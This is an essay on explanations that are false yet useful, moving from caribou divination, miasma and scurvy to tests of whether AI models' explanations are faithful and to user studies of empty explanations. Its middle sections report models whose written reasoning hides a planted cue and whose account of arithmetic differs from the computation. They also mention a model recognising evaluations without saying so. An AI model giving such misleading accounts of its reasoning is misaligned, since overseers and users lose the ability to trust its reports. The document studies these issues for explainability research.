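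### Caribou and cracked bones

In the story of the map, the false belief helps, if at all, by calming people. The American sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore proposed a cleverer mechanism in *Divination: A New Perspective* (1957), in which a belief helps people because it has no connection with the facts.

The Naskapi, who hunted caribou in Labrador and Quebec, used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over hot coals until it cracked, then read the cracks and burnt spots as a map of where to hunt. According to *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making* (Barrett and Doughty, 1999), they did this when caribou were scarce and the community was in danger. The cracks had nothing to do with where the caribou were. Moore suggested that this helped the hunters by keeping them from falling into habits, which the animals can learn to avoid. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has popularised the idea. Most people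 would consider it common sense to return to the site of the last kill, but the hunters did not, according to *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* in Nautilus.

The logic is sound if the caribou respond to the hunters. Suppose the hunters choose between two valleys and return to the last successful one nine times out of ten. A herd that always moves to the other valley will meet them only one time in ten. If the hunters use the bone to pick a valley at random, with equal odds, they will find the herd half the time wherever it goes. A hunter who understood this could toss a coin instead, without believing anything false. But it takes discipline to follow a coin against a hunch, and faith in the bone might supply it.

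In *Divination: "Adaptive" from Whose Perspective?* (1983), Vollweiler and Sanchez disputed the facts, arguing that the hunters did not behave randomly, that hunting did not drive the rise and fall of caribou numbers, and that people who practise divination commonly steer the result towards what they already want to do. If a hunter can heat another bone when he dislikes the first answer, the bones don't randomise his choice. Random choice may also do harm if where people last hunted doesn't affect where the caribou go. For example, if there are two valleys and a herd stays in the same one 70% of the time, hunters who go back there will find it 70% of the time, while those who follow the bone will find it only 50% of the time.

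Hong (2025), in *Divination*, objects more broadly that most theories of this kind rationalise divination after the fact. People who consult a diviner usually want to know something, and Hong thinks anthropologists should take that at face value even though the methods do not work. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, ask why such methods last if they are so bad at producing accurate information. Part of Hong's answer is that people report successes more readily than failures, as they would with wrong maps. The fact that a practice has lasted a long time is therefore poor evidence that it does any good. Hong's book gives the example of bloodletting, which doctors used for centuries although it rarely helped patients and often harmed them.

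### Foul air and sour fruit

The history of medicine offers better evidence, because officials recorded deaths. In the 1840s the English reformer Edwin Chadwick and many doctors believed the miasma theory, which held that cholera and other diseases came from the smell of rotting filth. The theory is false, since cholera is caused by a bacterium that people mostly swallow in water. But it gave people a reason to move sewage away from houses, and the sewage contained the bacterium. After the hot summer of 1858, when the stink of the Thames reached Parliament, Parliament paid for a system of sewers to carry London's waste downstream. When cholera returned in 1866, most of the deaths were in the East End, where the new system was not yet complete.

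The same theory had also led to a disastrous decision. During the epidemic of 1848–49, London's sewer authorities flushed the sewers to get rid of the smell, which washed the waste into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank. The physician John Snow suspected the water, and in 1854 he compared houses on the same south London streets that bought it from different companies. For every 10,000 houses, 315 people died where the company drew its water from the polluted stretch of the river, compared with 37 where it drew from further upstream. Neighbours breathed the same air, so foul air could not explain the difference, but the official inquiry into the epidemic still rejected Snow's view.

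Belief in foul air thus had a high r for building drains and a very low r for flushing them. It is harder to judge whether Londoners were better off with the theory than with none. Without it, they might have built the sewers later or listened to Snow sooner.

False theories of scurvy did clearer damage, because they led people to spoil a remedy they already had. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided 12 sick sailors into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind still blamed scurvy largely on damp air that blocked perspiration. He recommended preserving citrus juice by heating it until it thickened, which destroyed much of the vitamin.

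From 1795 the Royal Navy issued lemon juice, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. Many people thought the juice's acid prevented the disease. This mistake did no harm as long as sailors drank lemon juice. But limes are acidic too, and they grew in British colonies, so in the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. Lime juice has roughly a quarter of the vitamin C, and processing and storage destroyed much of that. Hardly anyone noticed the difference, because steamships had made voyages too short for most sailors to fall ill.

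Scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76 although its ships carried lime juice, and doctors began to doubt that the juice had ever been a cure. Some decided that tainted tinned meat caused the disease. On Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which sailed in 1901, the men inspected their tins for taint and got scurvy all the same. They recovered after eating fresh seal meat, which contains vitamin C. This seemed to confirm the theory, since fresh meat is not tainted. So the tainted-meat theory also led people to do something that worked, which made it harder to discover that the theory was wrong.

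### Accepting a theory for a job

A navy that used the acid theory only to justify issuing lemons would have benefited from it. In *What's so special about empirical adequacy?* (2017), the philosophers Sindhuja Bhakthavatsalam and Nancy Cartwright defend this kind of limited use. They argue against the common view that a scientific theory must get most of its observable predictions right before anyone may accept it. Someone who wants to cut bread, they say, should buy a bread knife. A Swiss Army knife does more things, but it costs more and cuts bread worse.

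They distinguish accepting a theory from believing it. Following the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, they define accepting a claim as having a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. A theory is acceptable for a job if it is right enough about the facts that the job requires. One of their examples is the economist Milton Friedman's remark that anyone who assumes leaves chase the sun can predict where they will face, even though leaves do not chase it. Another is a family of economic models in which all consumers are identical. Since identical people have no reason to trade, the models predict no trade. An economist who wants to explain the volume of trade should reject these models, but one who wants to understand booms and slumps may find them useful.

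This standard fits the medical cases well, because whether the foul-air theory was good enough depends on the decision. The theory correctly linked disease with sewage, which is what an engineer needs to know when deciding whether to drain a street. But it was wrong about whether people can catch the disease from drinking water, which a water company needs to know when deciding where to put its intake pipe.

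But people seldom know in advance which facts a job requires. The navy must have seen the change to limes as the same job with a cheaper fruit. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright know that a completely correct theory would solve this problem, but they think looking for one takes too much effort. They would rather trust a theory where long experience shows that it works, build prototypes and safety nets, and, where lives are at stake, "check, check, and double check". By that rule, the navy could trust lemons after using them for some 65 years, but it should have tested limes on a long voyage before switching.

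Their case is persuasive for people who know they are using a false or doubtful theory and can check the results. The applicant does not know this about the reason she was given, and she can check it only by paying off the car and applying again. The lender could test thousands of altered applications on its model in an afternoon, so it is much better placed to accept a false but useful rule on her behalf. It would then need to know r and to tell her that the rule was advice.

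### Inherited theories about a wheel

One weakness of the historical cases is that nobody can rerun them without the theory. In *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues came closer to doing this in a laboratory. They gave people a wheel with four spokes and a weight that could slide along each spoke, and asked them to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. A wheel spins up more easily if its weights are near the centre. It also gets a better start if the weights are placed unevenly, so that gravity helps to turn it from its starting position. The best design is a compromise between the two.

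People worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two wheels, with their speeds. The wheels got considerably faster along the chain. But when the experimenters showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, those at the end of the chains did no better than those at the start. They had improved the wheel by copying and adjusting, without understanding why it worked.

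In other chains, each person also wrote down a theory for the next. Most of the theories dealt with only one of the two factors, and some were wrong. People who inherited a theory about one factor concentrated on it in their own attempts, as one would expect of people who think they have the answer. They came to understand that factor better and the other one worse.

Yet the chains with theories produced wheels about as fast as the chains without them. On the applicant's scale, this resembles r at the break-even point, where the theories neither help nor do measurable harm. One reason may be that everyone could still see the two previous wheels, so a person with a bad theory could copy a good design. The harm might also appear only later, once people had got all they could from one factor and needed the other. The applicant has neither protection, because she sees no successful application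 to copy and each attempt takes her a year.

### The "chemical imbalance"

For decades, doctors and advertisers in the United States told people with depression that they had a chemical imbalance in the brain, usually a shortage of serotonin. In 2022 Joanna Moncrieff and colleagues reviewed the main lines of research on serotonin and found no consistent evidence that low levels or low activity cause depression. Some psychiatrists replied that specialists had long ago abandoned such a simple theory. Many had still thought it kind to tell patients about the imbalance, because it might relieve them of blame and encourage them to accept treatment.

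Kemp, Lickel and Deacon tested that hope in *Effects of a Chemical Imbalance Causal Explanation on Individuals' Perceptions of Their Depressive Symptoms* (2014). They recruited students who had been depressed and gave them a sham biological test. They told some that a chemical imbalance had caused their depression, and told the others that it had not. Those told they had an imbalance blamed themselves no less, so the explanation failed to give the comfort that was its main justification. They were also more pessimistic about recovering, less confident that they could improve a bad mood by their own efforts, and found drugs more credible than psychotherapy.

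Good's theorem is less reassuring here than in the applicant's case, because a patient's beliefs about depression may affect the depression, whereas the applicant's beliefs about her debts don't affect how the model scores her. Schwarz notes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that Good's proof assumes that learning something does not change how well an action turns out. His example is a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can find out for free who the villain is. The information is true, but it spoils the novel. Similarly, a patient who hears that her mood is a matter of brain chemistry may try to change it with less conviction, and so get less out of trying.

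Whether an explanation makes people pessimistic may depend on whether they think the cause can change. In *Fixable or Fate?* (2013), Lebowitz, Ahn and Nolen-Hoeksema found that people with symptoms of depression became less pessimistic after learning that the effects of genes and brain chemistry are malleable. So biological explanations don't always lead to pessimism.

In trials, antidepressants still do somewhat better than placebos on average, whatever the reason. The imbalance story can therefore be false and still have a reasonable r. Its value, like that of the applicant's explanation, depends on what the person would have done without it. A patient who would have refused all treatment may gain if the story persuades her to take a drug that works, but one who would have tried psychotherapy, which also works for many people, may lose if the story discourages her from trying it.

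The students' experiment doesn't show how often each of these happens. It measured expectations, not recovery, and its comparison group also received an answer of a sort, since those students learned that an imbalance was not to blame. In a later trial, *Framing Depression as a Functional Signal, Not a Disease* (2023), Schroder, Devendorf and Zikmund-Fisher showed videos to 877 people with a history of depression. Some videos described depression as a disease like any other, and others as a signal that something in a person's life needs attention. People who watched the second kind felt less stigma and had more hopeful beliefs about their depression. But the signal theory is also unproven, and every participant received one explanation or the other, so this trial also didn't show whether a doubtful explanation is better than none.

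## How the accuracy of an explanation of AI is tested

It ought to be easy to find out whether an explanation of a lender's model is accurate. The lender can change one detail of a loan application, leave the rest alone and see whether the decision changes, and it can repeat this as often as it likes. It can also read every number inside the model. Explanations of a patient's depression can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun the depression with one suspected cause removed.

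Testing an explanation is easier for AI than in medicine, but the lender still has no record of the model's true reason to compare with the explanation. The numbers inside a model have no labels, and several routes can lead to the same output. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of zebras from pictures of salmon. The program might rely on the animals' stripes and gills, or on the savannas and rivers in the background. Its answers alone don't show which it uses, and anyone who already knew wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what drove the output, by checking for properties that a faithful explanation should have.

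### Agreement with the model

One test is to turn the explanation into a rule and count how often the rule and the model reach the same decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that LIME and SHAP, two similar post-hoc methods, choose their simple models in much this way, using inputs close to the case being explained.

Suppose the lender has 100 applicants, 20 of them in the refused woman's postcode area, and "debt too high" means owing more than $10,000. The model in fact refuses everyone in the area. Outside it, the model refuses people who owe more than $15,000, but none of the 80 applicants there happens to owe between $10,000 and $15,000.

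| Applicants | Number | Model's decision | Rule's decision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, owing over $15,000 | 30 | Refuse | Refuse | 30 |
| Outside, owing under $10,000 | 50 | Lend | Lend | 50 |
| Inside, owing over $10,000 | 10 | Refuse | Refuse | 10 |
| Inside, owing under $10,000 | 10 | Refuse | Lend | 0 |

The rule matches the model for all 80 applicants outside the area and 10 of the 20 inside it, so overall agreement is 90%. Agreement inside the area is only 50%, no better than a coin toss would be expected to achieve, but this has little effect on the overall figure because most applicants live elsewhere. If there were 980 applicants outside the area and the rule still matched the model for all of them, overall agreement would rise to 99%, but the explanation would be just as bad for the 20 applicants inside.

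The woman owes $12,000, so she is one of the ten inside the area for whom the rule gives the right decision. The test counts her as a success, although the model would have refused her however much she owed. The rule's agreement with the model also depends on who applies. Her colleague with larger debts and a better address isn't among the 100, but he might owe $14,000 and still get the loan, which would show that the rule has the wrong threshold even outside the area.

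### Changing one detail

The 100 comparisons did not settle whether debt was the cause, but the lender can find out by running the model twice more. The lender first sets the applicant's debts to zero, and the model still refuses her. The lender then restores the $12,000 and changes only her postcode, and the model approves the loan.

Changing one detail at a time doesn't always show which details mattered. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant who owes $20,000, and either his debts or his address would be enough for a refusal. If the lender changes only one of these in the model's input, the model still refuses him because of the other, which suggests that the changed detail made no difference. The lender would have to change both to see that both mattered.

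The altered case should also be one that could occur. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method, which alters single facts, to the records of breast cancer patients, it produced patients who made no medical sense. A model's response to an impossible patient may reveal little about its responses to real ones, so the researchers compared real records that differed in no more than two details.

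The same test works on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can write out reasons for their answers. Mayne and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Under that principle, the vehicle should still go straight on, but this time the model chose to swerve. Models sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a single reversal could be chance, but that is less likely here because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way.

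### Scrambling the model

A cruder test asks only whether an explanation depends on the model at all. It became well known through work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly counted most towards a model's answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several ways of making these maps on neural networks, models that process a picture in a series of layers. The main test had three steps:

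1. Make a map for a trained network that recognises, say, a bird.
2. Replace the numbers the network has learned with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing learned is left.
3. Make a new map at each stage and compare it with the first.

Researchers tested maps of how a trained network recognised a bird by scrambling the network. A fully scrambled network can't recognise birds, so the map ought to change. It did change with the simplest method, which measures how much the network's score would shift if each pixel changed slightly. With two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, the map stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled.

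With another method, Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had scrambled many of the layers. But the method also marks whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. When the researchers included those signs in a numerical comparison, they found that the resemblance to the original explanation had vanished almost at once, which someone judging by eye could have missed.

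In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new pictures was no better than chance, yet the maps produced by Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. They argue that if a map of a medical scan looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

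Adebayo and colleagues found that some of the maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. This may be why the maps were so convincing. People expect a network that recognises birds to attend to the bird, and an outline of the bird seems to confirm that it does.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the scrambling test depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed earlier, passed when each picture contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. It highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random one.

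Passing the test doesn't prove much either. If the lender scrambled its model and fitted a new rule to the scrambled model's decisions, the rule would almost certainly change. "Debt too high" would therefore pass, even though it is false about the woman. The test is better at catching reasons that have no connection with the model, such as those from a component that has only learned to imitate loan officers' letters, which would still write "debt too high" for the same applications after the scrambling.

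### Planting a cue

Language models often write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Some researchers treat this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique. In 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the main claims relied on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's actual reasoning.

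Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer by supplying one of the causes themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the procedure. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B. They then ask again, adding a line that says a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the added line presumably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. The test checks the explanation against one known influence, but it can't reveal everything that influenced the answer.

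Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. One cue in their study, according to Barez and colleagues, was to reorder the options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position. When the cue pointed to wrong answers, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The pattern never appeared in their written reasoning, which gave detailed arguments for whichever option they had chosen.

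In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought before they answer. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, although *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes the 25% as a low for some kinds of hint rather than an overall rate. Reasoning models may still be more faithful than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites another study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful, but that study used only one kind of hint, which played on models' tendency to agree with the user.

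Mayne and colleagues think the test is becoming less useful because newer models are less easily swayed by such cues. If a cue doesn't change the model's answer, there is no influence to report in its reasoning. They quote Anthropic's statement in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

Newer models still leave things out of their reasoning. In a report on its 2026 model Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness, meaning the model recognises when it is being tested. The model did not always put this into words, so someone reading its reasoning could miss something that might affect how it behaved.

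### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can also look for the cause inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 and 59 make 95. When asked how, it gave the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The researchers traced the computation and found that the model had used a different method. One path through the model estimated the rough size of the total, about 92. Another worked out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two to get 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them. Its explanation would then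 be a plausible story about how people add, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave plausible reasons for choosing stockings.

Researchers can test this kind of tracing by altering the steps they find. When Claude named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found a step that stood for Texas. They replaced it with California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This works like the lender's test, except that the detail they changed was inside the model.

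Anthropic says that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. It is also too slow for checking a lender's daily refusals, since Anthropic says a few dozen words can take a person several hours to analyse.

Despite the addition example, models' accounts of themselves are sometimes accurate. When Claude found the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it had worked through the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step in its internal computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from other experiments that models can describe their internal states accurately, but do so inconsistently. It also points out that a model may give an accurate description without inspecting itself. For example, a model may correctly call itself a "transformer-based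 language model" (a transformer is a common design for such programs) only because it learned to in training. In the terms used earlier, that statement is true but ill-grounded.

### Predicting the next decision

If an explanation is faithful, it should help people predict what the model will do in other cases. Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a test. A model reads a patient's details, for example those of a heart patient, then gives a diagnosis and explains it. A second model sees the details and the diagnosis, and predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers then run the first model on the similar patient and check which predictions were right.

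Because there is less to gain when prediction is already good, they divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 30%. A score of zero means the explanations made no difference, and a negative score means they misled. This test bears most directly on whether a false explanation is better than none, because it is the only one of the tests that compares having an explanation with not having one.

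The results are the best evidence so far in favour of models' explanations of themselves. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. At best, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

Part of this benefit might come from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the Claude models from 30.2% to 28.0%. The models' own explanations were consistently better, which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge, but the other models' explanations did nearly as well. Most of the benefit seems to come from a plausible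 account of why anyone might give that answer, which often happens to fit the model.

The averages also hide cases where explanations mislead. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predicting models get the case wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models whose rates they list. Explanations helped far less with moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6%, than with diabetes, where it was 42.8%. The researchers found little sign that models were hiding prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, a change in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but a change in race or sex did not.

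The lender's false reason shows how much an average can hide. Suppose somebody knows only that the model refused the woman, and guesses that it will refuse the other 99 applicants too. The guess will be right for 30 of the 80 applicants outside the area and all 19 of her neighbours, 49 in total. Given "debt too high" and the $10,000 threshold, the same person will be right about all 80 outside the area and 9 of the 19 neighbours, 89 in total. The reason adds 40 correct predictions out of a possible 50, a score of 80%, which is more than twice that of any model in the study. Yet it is false about the woman, and for her neighbours it is worse than no reason at all, because it cuts the correct predictions from 19 to 9.

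Most of the predictions in this research came from other models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also collected predictions from people. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance.

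The volunteers' comments suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the second question. When the second question changed a condition that the explanation had left out, people had to guess. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them away from a correct answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that the model would count police officers as being in danger. GPT-4 is an old model, and 28 people is a small group, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is what we would expect if the explanations satisfied people more than they informed them.

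### When the tests disagree

The explanation "debt too high" agrees with the model 90% of the time and predicts most of its decisions, but fails when the lender changes the woman's debts. Claude's account of how it adds is similar, since anyone who believed that it carried the one would correctly predict its answer to most sums. Tests that researchers designed for the same purpose can also give conflicting results like these.

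Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed the planted-cue test because they never mentioned the cue, and put them through two other tests. In the first, they replaced the written reasoning with three dots and checked whether the model's answer changed. If it did, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer. In the second, they trained the model to forget the content of one written step at a time and checked again. Many of the chains passed, including more than half in some models. The two tests also gave different results from each other. One small Google model did relatively well on the first and badly on the second, while a small Meta model showed the reverse.

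Some researchers argue that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it false, because a short text can't contain everything that happens in a large computation. They had each model answer the same questions many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. The model could therefore put the hint into words, even if it usually did not. When the hint was hidden in formatting, extra attempts made little difference.

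This is a fair objection to calling every omission a falsehood, but it is less reassuring for users, who normally see one answer, not 16. If a model mentioned the professor only one time in ten, there would still be a 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts. Barez and colleagues accept that tests with hints can overstate the problem, but they count completeness as part of faithfulness, at least for the factors that mattered most. "Debt too high" is an incomplete explanation that could mislead the neighbour who owes $20,000. His debts alone would have been enough for a refusal, but if he pays them off and applies again, the model will refuse him because of his address.

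The disagreements also matter to developers who want to make explanations more faithful, because they have to choose a test to train on. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do well on one test and then gave them the others. Four of the tests altered the written reasoning, in ways such as cutting it short or inserting a mistake. Training on one of these four improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons (67%). Training on the forgetting test improved scores on the tests of other kinds more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons (85%).

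Some of these tests reward opposite behaviours. If researchers insert a mistake into the reasoning, a faithful model should change its answer, but if they only reword the reasoning, it should not. A model that changes its answer whenever the text changes would do well on the first test and badly on the second, while one that ignores its own reasoning would do the opposite. A developer could call either model faithful by reporting only the test it passed.

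## Empty explanations of AI: what users notice

People who use AI can seldom run the tests that researchers run. The refused applicant can't change her postcode in the lender's model and see what happens. She can only read the explanation and judge whether it explains anything. To find out how much of an explanation's effect comes from its content, researchers give some people an informative explanation, some an empty one like "application does not meet our lending criteria", and some none, then compare the results.

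### A salad for somebody's mother

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted the copier experiment to a diet app. They asked 30 people in Germany, all with a background in IT, to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all. The app, a mock-up that calculated nothing, recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw explanations that mentioned calories and nutritional values and gave the app's certainty about its recommendation.

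Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. All four who had seen empty explanations said they put the algorithm's recommendation above the mother's tastes. Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight of the ten people with empty explanations felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six with real explanations and two with none.

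The groups had only ten people each, and Eiband and colleagues described their results without testing them statistically. If the empty explanations had no effect and four of the 20 people in the first two groups would have picked the salad anyway, all four would still end up in the group with empty explanations about 4% of the time (210 of the 4,845 ways to choose four people from 20).

The wording of the explanations is a bigger problem. The empty explanation of the meals included the words "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", and the reason it gave was that the algorithm had calculated this. Although that reason is empty, the promise of a better result has content, and three of the people who turned down the salad mentioned it. Some of those who chose the salad may therefore have been responding to a claim about the mother's diet, and not just to the word "since".

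### Explanations that look wrong

An empty explanation contains little to object to, but when an explanation does have content, people notice if it looks wrong. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students watch a program label 40 pictures as cats or dogs. Some students saw only the labels, while others also saw highlights on the parts of the picture that had supposedly led to the label. The highlights covered eyes, ears and snouts for some of these students, and the background or a nondescript patch of fur for others. The researchers fixed the program's accuracy at either 95% or 70%.

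The students then predicted whether the program would label 50 new pictures correctly. Those who had seen the senseless highlights expected more mistakes than the other students, although they had watched the program succeed just as often. Sensible highlights did not raise anyone's expectations. The students who had seen no explanations were already fairly close to the truth.

Nourani and colleagues drew the highlights by hand, without a real program for them to explain. They point out that a real program might well rely on a patch of grass, in which case the senseless-looking highlight would be accurate. An accurate explanation could then leave people with a worse estimate of the program's accuracy than no explanation would. Their distrust might still be sensible in the long run, because a program that recognises dogs by the grass is likely to fail indoors.

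A recent experiment with robots had a similar result. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, tested a justification about eating cookies with friends, which people found plausible from a human but not from a robot. When a robot gave it, they were more inclined to suspect a hidden catch, trusted the robot less and accepted its offer less often. A true reason as odd as "age of automobile" might harm a lender in a similar way.

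### Chess puzzles and pensions

Eiband and colleagues measured trust and choices, but not learning. Two studies from the University of Tulsa added a test of learning. In the first, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), online workers practised on up to ten chess puzzles. The puzzles involved forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. An AI assistant recommended the best move. One group also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". Another saw an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried up to five test puzzles without help.

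The researchers scored each puzzle by speed and number of moves:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

Someone who solved a puzzle in two moves and 50 seconds would therefore score 1/√100, or 0.1.

| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

For a two-move solution, test scores of 0.129 and 0.102 correspond to times of about 30 and 48 seconds. People given informative explanations did statistically significantly better than those given empty ones, but not significantly better than those given none. The group with empty explanations did best during practice, significantly better than the group with none, but its score then fell by 21% in the test. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the empty explanations gave people confidence in the assistant and so in themselves, which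 didn't help once the assistant was gone. That is plausible, but they did not measure confidence. They also discarded attempts that were unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, which left only 70 people in the test results. This could distort the comparison, because people who had learned little were presumably more likely to give up.

The second study was larger and used a task that few people knew anything about. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans, in three groups of 63, when imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the American state pension. Waiting past 62, up to the age of 70, means larger monthly payments for a shorter time. Participants saw details such as each person's marital status and how long they would live. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer, so even the group without explanations got feedback.

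One empty explanation read, "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative version added that the person would live a long time and should therefore wait for larger payments. Participants then completed ten test cases without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

| Explanation | Average error in practice | Average error in test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
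| Empty | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

People who had read informative explanations were about half a year closer to the best age than those who had read empty ones. Their advantage of 0.35 years over people with no explanations was not quite statistically significant, though they earned significantly larger bonuses. Empty explanations gave no advantage over none. Shymanski and colleagues call those two groups equivalent, meaning they could rule out a difference of half a year or more. But that margin is larger than the 0.35 years that informative explanations gained over none, so empty explanations could have done a fair amount of harm and the groups would still have counted as equivalent.

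### What the satisfaction ratings measured

In the pension study, people were equally satisfied with the assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether its explanations were informative or empty. But two of the three statements behind this rating were about enjoyment. One was "I enjoyed the AI agent", and another was about enjoying the collaboration. People can enjoy using an assistant without feeling that they understand anything, so the similar ratings don't show that users can't tell informative explanations from empty ones.

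Other statements came closer to describing the feeling of understanding, such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better". Users rated the informative explanations somewhat higher than the empty ones on these statements, but the study was too small to establish whether the two kinds differed or were equivalent. Some users may therefore have noticed that the empty explanations didn't help.

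Some of the ratings also correlated with performance. People who were more satisfied with the practice section made smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.39), as did those who rated the explanations as more helpful (−0.32). Satisfaction with the assistant was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). Satisfaction with the practice section accounted for only about 15% of the variation in error, and even this may overstate how well people knew what they had learned. They gave their ratings after seeing their errors and bonuses in the test, so those who had done well could easily infer that the practice had prepared them.

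### Empty explanations compared with none

Shymanski and colleagues predicted in both studies that people would be more satisfied with empty explanations than with none, but neither study found this. In the chess study, the ratings leaned slightly the other way, perhaps because it annoyed people that the rest of the screen blurred each time an explanation appeared. In the pension study, the group without explanations could not rate the assistant, since it had never explained anything to them, so the researchers could compare only satisfaction with the practice section.

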